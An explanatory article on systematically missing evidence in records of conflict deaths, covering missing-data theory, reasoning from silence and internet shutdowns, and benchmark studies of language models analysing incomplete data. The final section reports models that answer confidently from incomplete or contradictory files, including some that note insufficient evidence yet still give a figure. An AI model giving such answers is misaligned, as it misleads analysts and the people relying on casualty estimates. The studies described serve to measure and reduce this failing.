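# Systematically missing evidence in AI-assisted analysis

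## What systematically missing evidence is

Evidence is systematically missing when its absence depends on the thing under study. Suppose a researcher estimates how many people an army killed in a town from the reports that townspeople sent out. If witnesses died or fled, soldiers held the road, and the phone network failed on the first night, then the violence itself kept reports from getting out, and the worse it was, the fewer reports the researcher has. Ordinary gaps, such as a lost notebook or a reporter on holiday, make the count smaller and less precise. Gaps that grow with the violence also bias the count in one direction, and collecting more reports from the same senders will not correct that bias.

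*Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict* (Price and Ball, 2014) contrasts data on killings with ordinary business data. Price and Ball both worked for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which estimates deaths in conflicts. A shop can count every item it sold last year, but someone counting killings has only partial records, such as press stories, a few videos, a human rights group's list, and testimony given to a truth commission years later. Nobody knows what share of the killings these records capture, and a government can shrink that share by cutting communications, as happened during the killings in Iran in January 2026.

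AI-assisted analysis is work in which a language model or another machine-learning system reads records of events and produces a summary, ranking, alert or forecast that people then act on. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), speaking as director of the US intelligence agency that analyses satellite imagery, described AI that helps sift millions of detections a day. The UN humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, runs an alert service called HDX Signals, which covers conflict, hunger and displacement. It sends a conflict alert when the deaths recorded over 30 days by ACLED, a project that logs political violence worldwide, number at least 100 and reach a level not seen for one to three years (OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data, *Armed conflict*). If 300 people died in a country in a month and ACLED learned of only 60, no conflict alert would go out.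 When an alert does go out, GPT-5 writes the summary, under instructions to use only the information provided and to be brief if there is little of it (Centre for Humanitarian Data, *Prompts*). By early 2025, the UN's emergency fund had used the service to inform more than $46 million of allocations (Centre for Humanitarian Data, *HDX Signals*). Forecasts also depend on what gets recorded. VIEWS, a machine-learning system from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, uses past violence as one of its inputs. For Sudan, PRIO (2025) gave the system's forecast of 4,300 battle deaths in 2026 beside roughly 7,200 recorded so far in 2025, a figure that can include only deaths that somebody managed to report.

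### Rubin's three cases

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a value being missing depends on. The scheme goes back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may safely ignore the process that made data go missing. The three names now in use came slightly later. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's paper did not mention "missing completely at random". It paired "missing at random" with a separate condition, that the data in hand be "observed at random", and the two conditions together amount to the modern term.

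A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. A human rights office has a list of 200 violent incidents in one province over one year, 100 in towns and 100 in villages, and wants to know how many people died in each incident.

Suppose a disk failure wipes a random tenth of the death tolls. These tolls are *missing completely at random*, meaning that the chance of a gap is the same for every incident. The tolls that survive are therefore a fair sample, and the office can multiply their average by 200 to estimate the total, with only some loss of precision.

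Now suppose the gaps come from bad roads. Field teams established the toll for 90 of the 100 town incidents but only 30 of the 100 village ones, and within each group the chance of a visit did not depend on how many people had died. The known tolls average 2 in towns and 6 in villages. These data are called *missing at random*, which can be misleading because the gaps are concentrated in the villages. The term means that the gaps depend only on something the office can see, here whether the incident was in a town or a village. Averaging all 120 known tolls gives 3 per incident and 600 deaths for the province, which is too low. Averaging towns and villages separately, then applying each average to all 100 incidents in its group, gives 200 plus 600, or 800 deaths, which is right apart from sampling error.

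Finally, suppose soldiers sealed off the villages where they had killed the most people. The 30 village tolls in the file are then the lowest. If the 70 sealed villages averaged 12 deaths, the villages lost 1,020 people and the province 1,220, so the office's careful figure of 800 misses a third of the dead. These tolls are *missing not at random*, the statistical name for systematically missing evidence, because the chance that a value is missing depends on the unseen value itself. The spreadsheet in this case is identical to the one that bad roads produced.

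Let $y$ stand for all the values, $y_{obs}$ for the observed values and $r$ for the pattern of gaps, following Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. Data are missing completely at random when $p(r \mid y) = p(r)$, and missing at random when the weaker condition $p(r \mid y) = p(r \mid y_{obs})$ holds. When neither holds, the pattern depends on the unobserved values even after accounting for the observed values.

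Whether data are missing at random depends on which variables the analysis includes. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definitions. In the bad-roads case, if the file loses the column that marks each incident as town or village, the tolls are no longer missing at random, because they are missing more often where they are high and nothing left in the file accounts for it. Extra columns therefore usually help, but not always. For a Stockholm health survey that followed changes in sexual identity, Mathur and colleagues judged that the analysis should leave out income, because including it pulled the estimated effects toward zero. They want analysts to defend "missing at random" by describing the mechanism behind the gaps. For a conflict, that means knowing who collected the reports and which roads they could use.

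"Missing at random" can be defined in two ways, and the difference matters for records of violence. One definition concerns only the gaps that occurred, and the other concerns every gap the process could have produced. Seaman and colleagues recount an exchange between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, over a dataset in which every value happened to be observed. Heitjan called it missing at random because nothing was missing. Diggle, using the second definition, disagreed because the chance of observing a value had depended on the value, so another draw could have hidden some. Diggle's definition is safer for conflict records, because a month in which every known incident has a death toll offers little reassurance if the army would have sealed off the area in a worse month.

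### Two districts

Everything above assumes a list with some blank cells. Registers of deaths usually have a worse problem, because an unreported death has no row at all. The analyst wants to know how many rows are missing but has no blank cells to count.

The useful quantity here is the reporting probability, which is the chance that an event appears in the record if it happened. An example with two districts is enough to show the problems that arise when this probability varies.

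| | District A | District B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True deaths | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Reporting probability | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded deaths | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Recorded deaths ÷ 0.8 | 100 | 50 | 150 |

An analyst who ranks the districts by recorded deaths puts A first, with twice as many as B, although B actually had twice as many deaths as A. This is a selection effect, a false pattern produced by the way cases entered the record. The A-to-B ratio of recorded deaths equals the ratio of true deaths times the ratio of reporting probabilities, here ½ × 4 = 2. Because B had twice as many deaths, the ranking flips when a death in A is more than twice as likely to be reported as a death in B.

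The last row of the table shows how an analyst who knows the record is incomplete can still go wrong when correcting for it. The analyst might take the 80% recording rate from a thorough study of A and apply it to both districts. The estimate for A is then exactly right, but the estimate for B is only 50, which brings the total to 150 and leaves out half the deaths. The ranking also stays the same, because dividing two numbers by the same figure never changes their order. The result looks more trustworthy than the raw count because it has been corrected.

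Some questions can still be answered from an incomplete record. If each death in B had the same 20% chance of being recorded, whoever the victim, then the 40 recorded deaths are a fair sample of B's dead, and the share of women among them is a fair estimate. The total still can't be estimated from the record alone. If the people who killed women also hid the bodies, the share of women can't be either.

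Missing records can distort when killings happened as well as where. A journalist once asked HRDAG for its list of documented deaths in Syria, to build a graphic of the killing over time. *Why raw data doesn’t support analysis of violence* explains why HRDAG refused. In its example, a team observes 100 killings on Thursday, 120 on Friday and 80 on Saturday, so the violence seems to peak on Friday. But suppose the team recorded two thirds of the killings on Thursday, 80% on Friday, when it worked especially hard, and only half on Saturday, when some members stayed home with their families. Then 150 people died on Thursday, 150 on Friday and 160 on Saturday, which makes Saturday the deadliest day despite having the fewest recorded killings. HRDAG describes such swings in coverage as well within the range it finds in real conflicts. A documented count is the number of deaths a source has verified,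 so it can normally serve only as a minimum, and HRDAG would vouch for its total only in that sense. The size of the list did not help, because large samples approach the truth when researchers draw them at random, and this list was not a random sample.

### Why the record alone cannot settle it

District B has 40 recorded deaths. The true number could be 40 if every death was reported, 50 if 80% were, 200 if 20% were, or 400 if 10% were. Recorded deaths equal true deaths times the reporting probability, and both of those are unknown, so no method can determine the true number from the 40 records alone.

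Molenberghs and colleagues proved a much more general version for data with holes. Any model of incomplete data splits into two factors:

$$f(y_{obs}, y_{mis}, r) = f(y_{obs}, r) \times f(y_{mis} \mid y_{obs}, r)$$

One factor describes the data in the file, including which values are missing. The other describes what the missing values would be, and it comes entirely from the modeller's assumptions. A statistician can therefore fit a model in which values are missing not at random, then replace its second factor with one under which they are missing at random. The fit to the observed data stays the same, but the predictions for the missing data change. In the province, one model predicts 12 deaths in each of the 70 unvisited villages and its counterpart predicts 6, and both match the office's spreadsheet perfectly.

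So no general test can tell the two conditions apart. Statisticians have tested one against the other, and Molenberghs and colleagues do not dismiss these tests, but each is valid only within a family of models that the analyst has already assumed. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) explains that checking a model of how the data went missing would require the missing data.

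Analysts can sometimes draw correct conclusions from data that are not "missing at random". *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) identifies mechanisms that violate this condition but leave the quantity of interest the same as under it, so the standard method still gives the right answer. In *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022), Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues review other mechanisms that let an analyst recover what the complete data would show, given assumptions about which variables influence which gaps. Where no such assumption is credible, they point to bounds, the lowest and highest values the data allow, and to sensitivity analysis, which checks how far a conclusion moves as the assumptions change. All these methods rely on something from outside the record. So does leaving the numbers uncorrected, since, as Price and Ball observe, anyone who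 compares raw counts across months or regions has assumed equal reporting in all of them.

Outside data can replace a guess with a smaller one. Suppose interviewers find 50 families in district B who each lost one person, and ten of those 50 dead appear in the record. That puts the reporting probability at 20%, so B's 40 recorded deaths imply a toll of 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200, the true figure. But interviewers can only find families with survivors. If soldiers also killed whole households, and those deaths were recorded less often than the rest, the reporting probability in B would be below 20% and the toll above 200.

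## What the absence of a report shows

District B had 40 recorded deaths, but sometimes there are no records at all. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether soldiers attacked a particular village last week, searches every available source, and finds no mention of an attack. How much that should reassure anyone depends on how likely a report would have been if the attack had happened.

### The odds rule

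Let $d$ be the chance that a report appears if the attack happened, which is the reporting probability of the previous section. Let $f$ be the chance that a false report appears if there was no attack. The odds of an event are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it did not, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' theorem, an analyst who learns something new should multiply the prior odds by the probability of that observation if the event happened, divided by its probability if the event did not happen. Silence has probability $1-d$ if there was an attack and $1-f$ if there was none, so

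$$\text{odds after silence} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

Suppose the analyst gave the attack a 10% chance before searching, and nobody invents attacks, so $f = 0$. If the village has good phone coverage and a busy local press, $d$ might be 0.9. An empty search then changes the odds to 1/9 × 0.1, or 1 to 90, and the probability falls to about 1%. If the village is remote and $d$ is 0.1, the same empty search changes the odds to 1/9 × 0.9, or 1 to 10, and the probability falls only to about 9%. Reporting "no attack" in the remote village would be over-closure, which means answering "it did not happen" from a record that is incomplete for the question. Reporting "unknown" in the well-covered village would be under-closure, the opposite mistake.

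Rare false reports change these figures little. With $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, silence brings the probability down to about 1%. False reports matter more in places with poor coverage and many rumours. If $d$ and $f$ are both 0.1, silence leaves the probability at 10%, and if $f$ is larger than $d$, silence slightly raises it.

As long as $d$ is larger than $f$, silence lowers the probability that the event happened. The LessWrong essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains that the probability before looking is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result. In the remote village there is a 1% chance of a report, which would make the attack certain, and a 99% chance of silence. For the average to be 10%, the probability after silence must be about 9%.

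Analysts usually search several sources, and counting the ones with no report can mislead them if the sources aren't independent. Suppose five news outlets each had an even chance of reporting the attack. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5^5, or about 3%, and five silences cut the probability of an attack from 10% to about 0.3%. But if all five rely on the same stringer, none of them will report the attack if the stringer has fled. Their five silences are then only as informative as one, and the probability falls only to about 5%.

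The chance of a report can also depend on how bad the attack was. Suppose the village has a 90% chance of no attack, an 8% chance of a small one and a 2% chance of a massacre. Survivors of a small attack get word out 60% of the time, but a massacre leaves few witnesses, so $d$ is only 0.2. After a week of silence, the chance of a small attack has dropped from 8% to 3.4%, but the chance of a massacre has dropped only from 2% to 1.7%. If there was an attack, the chance that it was a massacre has risen from one in five to one in three. Large killings can also be harder to hide than small ones, in which case silence lowers the chance that an attack was a massacre. Using a single value of $d$ for all attacks would miss both effects.

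### Sober on absence of evidence

People often answer arguments from silence by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober tested this claim in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities, which is the fraction in the odds rule, measures how strongly the observation favours it.

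In Sober's main example, finding a fossil intermediate in form between two living species favours the hypothesis that they share an ancestor. It follows that failing to find one favours separate ancestry, so the slogan is literally false, though the evidence can be very weak. Suppose searchers would find an intermediate 1% of the time if the species had a common ancestor and 0.1% of the time if they did not. Finding one multiplies the odds of common ancestry by ten, while failing to find one multiplies them by 0.99/0.999, which barely changes them. The absence of a fossil is weak evidence because fossils rarely form. Silence from a remote village is also weak evidence, because events there are rarely reported.

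Sober adds a condition that is directly relevant to conflict records. An analyst who knows more than "no intermediate turned up" must use the fuller description, which can support the opposite conclusion. Finding fossils that are not intermediate is a different observation from finding no fossils, and it may or may not favour separate ancestry.

Suppose the village has a clinic that files a weekly report. If there was an attack, the clinic reports the wounded 30% of the time, files an ordinary report 10% of the time, perhaps under pressure, and sends nothing 60% of the time. If there was no attack, it files an ordinary report 95% of the time and sends nothing 5% of the time. An analyst who knows only that no report mentions an attack should lower the probability of an attack from 10% to about 7%. An analyst who sees an ordinary report from the clinic should lower it to about 1%. One who sees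 that the clinic sent nothing should raise it to 57%, because a missing report is twelve times as likely after an attack as without one. A keyword search for "attack" returns the same empty result in the last two cases, so the analyst also has to check whether the usual reports arrived.

Sober also discusses a fishing net whose mesh is too wide to hold small fish. The net would catch only large fish whether all the fish in the lake are large or only half of them, so the catch cannot help anyone choose between those hypotheses. In a conflict, the mesh corresponds to a source's coverage, meaning the places, dates and kinds of event it could have recorded. If a newswire has nobody in a province and takes no reports from it, then $d$ and $f$ are both zero there, the fraction in the odds rule equals 1, and the newswire's silence does not change the probability.

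This is hard to use because someone has to supply a value for $d$. An analyst who has no idea what $d$ is, but trusts that nobody invents attacks, can conclude only that, without a report, the probability of an attack is somewhere between zero and the prior.

### A blackout as evidence

A communications blackout affects the calculation twice. It lowers $d$, so that silence becomes weaker evidence against an attack. It is also an observation in its own right, and if governments cut the network more often when they are attacking people, the blackout is evidence for an attack. The full rule multiplies the prior odds by both factors:

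$$\text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{shutdown} \mid \text{event})}{P(\text{shutdown} \mid \text{no event})} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

Here $d$ and $f$ are the chances of a report while the network is down.

Suppose there are 1,000 village-weeks, 100 with an attack and 900 without. The government cuts the network in 40% of the weeks with an attack, and only one in ten attacks during a shutdown gets reported. So 40 attacks happen during a shutdown, and 36 of those go unreported. The number of weeks with a shutdown but no attack depends on how the government uses shutdowns.

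| | Shutdown in 2% of quiet weeks | Shutdown in 20% of quiet weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, shutdown, no report | 36 | 36 |
| No attack, shutdown, no report | 18 | 180 |
| Probability of an attack | 67% | 17% |

Where shutdowns are otherwise rare, the analyst who started with a 10% probability of an attack should raise it to 67% after a week with a shutdown and no report of an attack. The shutdown alone would raise it to 69%, and the lack of a report lowers it slightly. Where shutdowns are routine, the same week raises the probability to only 17%.

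A low probability can still justify acting. In Myanmar in January 2025, the military cut internet and phone lines in Tamu township while it was bombing nearby towns. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) quotes a humanitarian aid worker who described people watching their phone connections and going into underground shelters the moment the signal dropped, because they had learned that a lost signal meant an airstrike was coming. An hour in a shelter is a small burden compared with being outside when bombs fall, so even a 17% chance of an airstrike would be reason enough to go.

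### How often governments shut down the internet, and why

The 2% and 20% above are made up, but Iraq comes close to the second figure. Cloudflare, whose network carries more than a fifth of web traffic, publishes a quarterly count of internet disruptions, and its *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026) covers July to September. *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that governments ordered 19 of the 49, and that 18 of those were in Iraq, all timed to national exams to stop cheating. If each fell on a different day, Iraq had a shutdown on about one day in five that quarter.

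An analyst who knows more than that daily rate can do much better than 17%. The Iraqi closures lasted between 15 and 90 minutes and followed a strict schedule. The government announces them beforehand. The Internet Society (2026), a non-profit that tracks shutdowns, records a video message in which the communications minister confirmed them, and a published timetable of 15 middle-school exams between 26 August and 12 September. A closure on that timetable would have happened with or without an attack, so it is no evidence of one. It also changes $d$ little, because people can report an attack once the network returns at breakfast time. If nothing has surfaced a day later, the probability of an attack is back near 1%. This reasoning does not apply to a shutdown in the same country that starts at an unannounced hour and lasts for days. Shafaq News' *Iraq's reduced internet shutdown during exams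 sparks debate over effectiveness* recalls that the Iraqi authorities imposed near-total shutdowns and blocked social media during the October 2019 protests. The useful frequency is therefore that of similar shutdowns, at the same hour and of the same length, and a national average can be badly wrong.

Sudan also shut down its internet for exams, during a civil war. Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026) lists ten such shutdowns between 13 and 23 April 2026, each lasting about three and a half hours from 13:45 local time. Someone who knew only that a country in civil war had lost its internet ten times in eleven days might reasonably fear that the fighting was the cause.

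Exam closures dominate Cloudflare's list partly because of how Cloudflare counts. The digital rights organisation Access Now and its #KeepItOn coalition keep a separate list. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, of which conflict triggered 125, protests and political instability 64, elections 12 and exams only 11. Access Now counts one shutdown per exam period, however many times the network goes down, so the six exam shutdowns it lists for Iraq in 2025 cover 36 nationwide cuts and 16 more in Iraqi Kurdistan. The list also includes blocks on single platforms such as Telegram. An analyst who took 11 in 313 as the share of outages with an innocent explanation would be far too alarmed by the next Iraqi outage.

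Rosson and Anthonio also found that 70 of the 313 shutdowns, or 22%, coincided with grave human rights abuses such as murder, torture or apparent war crimes in the same area and period. The 22% can't replace the 40% in the odds rule, because it is the share of shutdowns that came with abuses. The rule needs the share of abuses that came with shutdowns and the share of ordinary periods that had one, and neither can be calculated from a list containing only shutdowns. How strongly a shutdown points to abuse depends on how common abuses were anyway. If they were under way in 1% of comparable places and periods, a shutdown multiplied the odds of abuse by about 29. If they were under way in 20%, as they might be during a war, it multiplied the odds by barely more than 1. The 22% is also probably too low, since shutdowns make abuses hard to document, and Rosson and Anthonio note that the full truth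 often comes out only later.

The shutdown records also have gaps. For 2025, Access Now lists 20 shutdowns by Russian authorities, 17 of them inside Russia. But it also describes emerging information that the government imposed hundreds to thousands of disruptions across virtually every region and broadly justified them as a defence against drones, even in places with no drone attacks. Anyone who used the 17 verified cases to estimate how often shutdowns happen would mistake an ordinary week in a Russian region for an emergency. Official statements don't fill the gaps either. Outside India, where the law requires the government to publish shutdown orders, authorities publicly acknowledged only 33% of the protest shutdowns that Rosson and Anthonio counted.

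Some internet shutdowns begin before any violence. Ugandan authorities ordered a nationwide shutdown ahead of the presidential election of 15 January 2026, according to Cloudflare. Because the vote was scheduled, the shutdown was mainly evidence of what the government expected or feared, and an analyst should compare it with shutdowns at other elections.

Other shutdowns continue indefinitely. Rosson and Anthonio count 75 that continued from 2025 into 2026, up from 54 a year earlier, and a later article, *Deliberately forgotten* (2026), reports that indefinite shutdowns are increasing each year. The start of such a shutdown may be strong evidence that something happened that week. A year later, the network is down every day whether or not there is an attack, so an outage on a given day is no evidence of one. $d$ is still 0.1, so a week without reports lowers the analyst's estimate only to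 9%, almost where it began. York's *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (2026) describes shutdowns as once rare but now a routine response to politically sensitive moments. As they become more routine, each new shutdown is weaker evidence that anything worse is happening, but it hides just as much.

The political scientist Anita Gohdes compared daily documented killings by the Syrian government with countrywide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013. State violence rose just before and during the outages, according to the digital rights group EFF. Gohdes concluded that the regime cut the network for tactical advantage, because opposition fighters who could not communicate were slower to respond to attacks. She also estimated how many deaths had gone undocumented before and during the outages. Underreporting was not systematically linked to the outages, so she found no support for the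 idea that the regime imposed them to hide atrocities. In terms of the odds rule, a Syrian outage in those years raised the probability of state violence without noticeably lowering $d$. Rosson and Anthonio, however, describe concealment as a regular purpose of shutdowns in conflict. Both can be right, since Gohdes studied one country early in its war, and the Syrian opposition may have had other ways of getting names out. But an analyst shouldn't assume that a shutdown has destroyed the record just because it could have.

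### When silence is a choice

Governments and armies, like sellers, decide what to publish about themselves. In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed that buyers should assume the worst when a seller who could prove a product's quality chooses not to. In both models, the seller can keep quiet but can't lie, because buyers can check whatever the seller discloses.

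The same reasoning applies to an army that knows how many civilians died in its operation and can prove the number by letting inspectors in. Suppose outsiders think 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 deaths are equally likely, and the army wants them to believe the number is as low as possible. If every army stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 50, so an army that had killed 0, 20 or 40 would do better to let inspectors in. The armies still silent would then be those that had killed 60, 80 or 100, an average of 80, so the army that had killed 60 would let inspectors in too. That would leave 80 and 100, an average of 90, so the army that had killed 80 would do the same. Only the army that had killed 100 would gain nothing by letting inspectors in, so outsiders could infer from an army's silence that it had killed 100.

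Economists call this process unravelling, and it depends on assumptions that often fail in a war. One is that disclosure does the army no harm. Inspectors may reveal troop positions, and restoring a network also lets the other side organise. Preventing that was the motive Gohdes found for cutting networks in Syria. Suppose opening the town harms an army as much as outsiders believing it killed 25 more people. The armies that killed 0, 20 and 40 still disclose, but the one that killed 60 would lower outsiders' estimate by only 20, so it stays silent. Outsiders can then conclude only that a silent army killed between 60 and 100 people.

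Another assumption is that the silent party has something to disclose. A provincial governor may have no count because nobody could reach the villages. Suppose half of all officials have no count, and outsiders can't tell which ones. Silence then raises the outsiders' estimate of the deaths only from 50 to 60. An official who knows that 80 or 100 people died can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no count, and outsiders who assume the worst will accuse many officials who had no number to give. An analyst therefore has to find out whether an office normally collects the figure before drawing conclusions from its silence. If a health ministry has published hospital deaths every month for years and stops in the month of a crackdown, outsiders know that it has the number. If it never published any, it may have no system for counting them.

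The argument also works only if outsiders know that a bulletin was due, because otherwise they can't hold its absence against the ministry. A newspaper reader who has never heard of the monthly hospital figures won't notice when they stop, so the ministry faces no consequences for stopping them. The same problem arises when an analyst gives a language model a folder of published documents to summarise. The folder holds only the bulletins that came out, so the model has no sign that one is missing unless the folder also includes the publication schedule or the model knows the schedule from elsewhere.

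## Whether language models notice that a record is incomplete

Suppose an analyst adds the publication schedule to the folder of ministry bulletins, and the bulletin for the month of the crackdown isn't there. To summarise the folder properly, a model has to detect that a bulletin is missing, judge whether the gap matters for the user's question, and tell the user. It may never compare the bulletins with the schedule. It may notice the gap and still conclude that hospital deaths were low all year. It may work out that the year's total is unknown but give one anyway because the user asked for it. Researchers have tested all three abilities, but mainly on spreadsheets, lists of paper titles and engineering problems, so the results apply to records of violence only by analogy.

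### Detecting a gap

One way to test detection is to remove part of a text and ask a model what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested models this way, and its subtitle gives the result: "Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing". Models have advanced a great deal since the paper came out in June 2025.

Newer models still overlook gaps in data files, however. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions that could be answered from spreadsheets or CSV files, then damaged the files to make the questions unanswerable. They deleted a column, a file or the values needed for the answer, entered two irreconcilable values for the same fact, or gave two different columns the same heading. After ten experts checked the damaged files, 1,205 unanswerable tasks remained. The models could write and run code. A model earned a full mark if it declined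 to answer or asked for clarification and gave the right reason, and half a mark if it noticed the problem but answered anyway.

The eight models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. GPT-5.5 did best, with 24% of the marks, and the others earned between 6% and 15%. Even GPT-5.5 gave no valid warning on about two thirds of the tasks.

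The models scored 16% on tasks with deletions and only 0.5% on tasks with contradictions. Code that refers to a missing column fails, which may alert the model to the deletion. But if a table gives two death tolls for the same massacre, the code runs normally and either adds them or uses the first.

Experiments with faulty tools have produced similar results. *AgentCheck* (2026) compared five AI agents by giving them the same faulty tool responses. In 40 of the 120 cases, the response was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty, faults that produce no error message. DeepSeek, the strongest agent, handled 29 of these 40 cases and 76 of the other 80. Llama, the weakest, handled 13 of the 40 and 64 of the other 80. When the agents had to find India's current population, three of the five reported a planted figure from the 2011 census as current, although the response included the year.

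Unreported deaths also produce no error message, and they are harder to spot than the deletions in TrustDABench, where the question refers to a column or period that the file should contain.

Shi and colleagues also examined the tasks in one of their two source datasets where models had failed to give a valid warning. In 75% of these failures, the model answered with no sign that it had noticed a problem. Some of the other answers acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient but still gave a figure. A model that gave no sign may still have noticed the problem and left out the warning, but most of these failures probably came before the writing stage.

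A model that refused every task would get full marks on the unanswerable ones. Shi and colleagues therefore made another 1,135 files with harmless changes, such as reordered rows, that left the right answer the same. Of these changes, adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations hurt performance most for all eight models. In a casualty table, such a row might mark a week as "no report received", and a model that read it as a week with no deaths would be treating missing data as zero.

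### Judging whether the record covers the question

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, used a benchmark named CROWN-QA to test judgement separately from detection. What each question asks about never appears in the evidence, and the model has to decide whether the answer is "no" or "unknown". One question asks whether a fictional conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The evidence lists three titles, none containing the phrase. In one version the titles come from the master index of the proceedings, so the right answer is "no". In the other they come from the highlights digest, so the right answer is "unknown". The question and the titles are identical in both versions, so a model can get both right only by considering how much of the proceedings the source covers.

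The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 such pairs, covering student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. A model that always answered "no" or always answered "unknown" would be right half the time, but it would never get both versions of a pair right.

Min and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open-weight models that run on a single graphics card, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. When the prompt gave no rule for choosing between "no" and "unknown", Qwen answered "no" for 37% of incomplete records, Haiku for 41% and Gemma for 76% (the over-closure rate). Qwen answered "unknown" for 22% of complete records, Haiku for 12% and Gemma for 1% (the under-closure rate). Qwen answered both the complete and incomplete versions correctly in 43% of pairs, Haiku in 48% and Gemma in 23%. The prompt still included the question of whether the "observed absence"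 justified a negative answer, which is more of a hint than a user gives by just asking whether an attack happened.

How the text conveyed coverage made a large difference. The table below gives the percentage of pairs with both answers right, among the 1,250 pairs in which the incomplete record was partial. The prompt included the rule to answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question.

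| How the text conveys coverage | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright ("this is the complete list") | 59% | 98% | 50% |
| Paraphrased ("the official registry of all X") | 70% | 99% | 43% |
| Implied by the type of source (master index or highlights digest) | 10% | 11% | 0% |
| Misleading mention of a complete source that may not be the one shown | 40% | 57% | 41% |

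Haiku applied the rule almost perfectly when words such as "complete" or "all" indicated the coverage, but it failed when it had to infer coverage from the kind of source. Nearly all the errors were on records that implied partial coverage. Under the four main prompts, the models answered correctly for 0% to 28% of these records, compared with 82% to 100% of those that implied complete coverage. Under three of the four prompts, Gemma never answered "unknown" for a record that implied partial coverage.

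Without a stated rule, Haiku answered "no" for 96% of the implied complete records and 87% of the implied partial ones. By the odds rule, its "no" multiplies the odds that the record was complete by 96/87, or about 1.1, so a user who sees only the answer learns almost nothing about coverage.

The sources that Min and colleagues used as partial were activity feeds, update bulletins, highlights digests and briefing summaries. Few careful readers would treat any of these as exhaustive, though someone could dispute the right answers, because a briefing summary might happen to list everything and the answers were set by design instead of by asking people. Under the main prompts, the models got at most 32% right on any of the four. Records of violence usually look like these sources. A news feed or weekly situation report seldom comes with a note of what it leaves out, so the reader has to work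 out its coverage from the kind of source it is.

In the remaining 1,250 pairs, the incomplete record fully covered a different scope from the one in the question, which Min and colleagues call scope mismatch. For example, a question might ask about papers in all tracks of a conference when the evidence is a full index of the main track only. In a conflict, someone might use a full list of hospital deaths to answer a question about all deaths. Models handled scope mismatch better than partial coverage. Without a stated rule, Haiku got both versions right in 69% of the mismatched pairs and 26% of the partial ones, while Gemma did so in 44% and 2%, respectively. A mismatch may be easier because both scopes appear in the text, so a model can compare "all tracks" with "main track".

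To see where the judgement went wrong, Min and colleagues had the models write down, in order, the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence, and whether the evidence was complete for the question. In wrong answers, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence, as in 45% of Haiku's errors, 50% of Qwen's and 72% of Gemma's. Mistakes about the scope of the question came first in about a quarter of each model's errors.

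### What prompts change

Min and colleagues tried seven prompts. Each cell of the next table gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate, across all 2,500 pairs.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
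| Rule, and answer "unknown" if uncertain | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, then review the first answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Write down both scopes | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |
| Write down both scopes, with step-by-step reasoning | 25% / 4% | 18% / 7% | 40% / 2% |

Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when uncertain cut its over-closure from 27% to 13% but raised its under-closure from 13% to 31%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the record is incomplete. If it is incomplete for 90 of an analyst's 100 questions, Qwen makes about 26 errors with the plain rule and about 15 with the instruction to abstain. If it is complete for 90 of the 100, Qwen makes about 15 errors with the plain rule and about 29 with the instruction. Analysts of violence are usually closer to the first situation, and wrongly reporting that nobody died is normally the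 worse mistake. An analyst who checks names against a complete prison register is in the second.

Asking Qwen to review its first answer made it more cautious but not much better at telling the two kinds of record apart. Its accuracy on implied partial records rose to 58%, the highest of any model with any prompt. But it also answered "unknown" for 46% of the implied complete records, and it got both versions right in only 14% of the implied pairs. The same instruction made Gemma less cautious, and its over-closure rose from 45% to 52%.

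Step-by-step reasoning reduced total errors for all three models. For Qwen and Haiku, the improvement came largely from complete records. When partial coverage was implied, Qwen's accuracy fell from 20% to 16% and Haiku's from 28% to 22%, while Gemma's rose from 0% to 7%.

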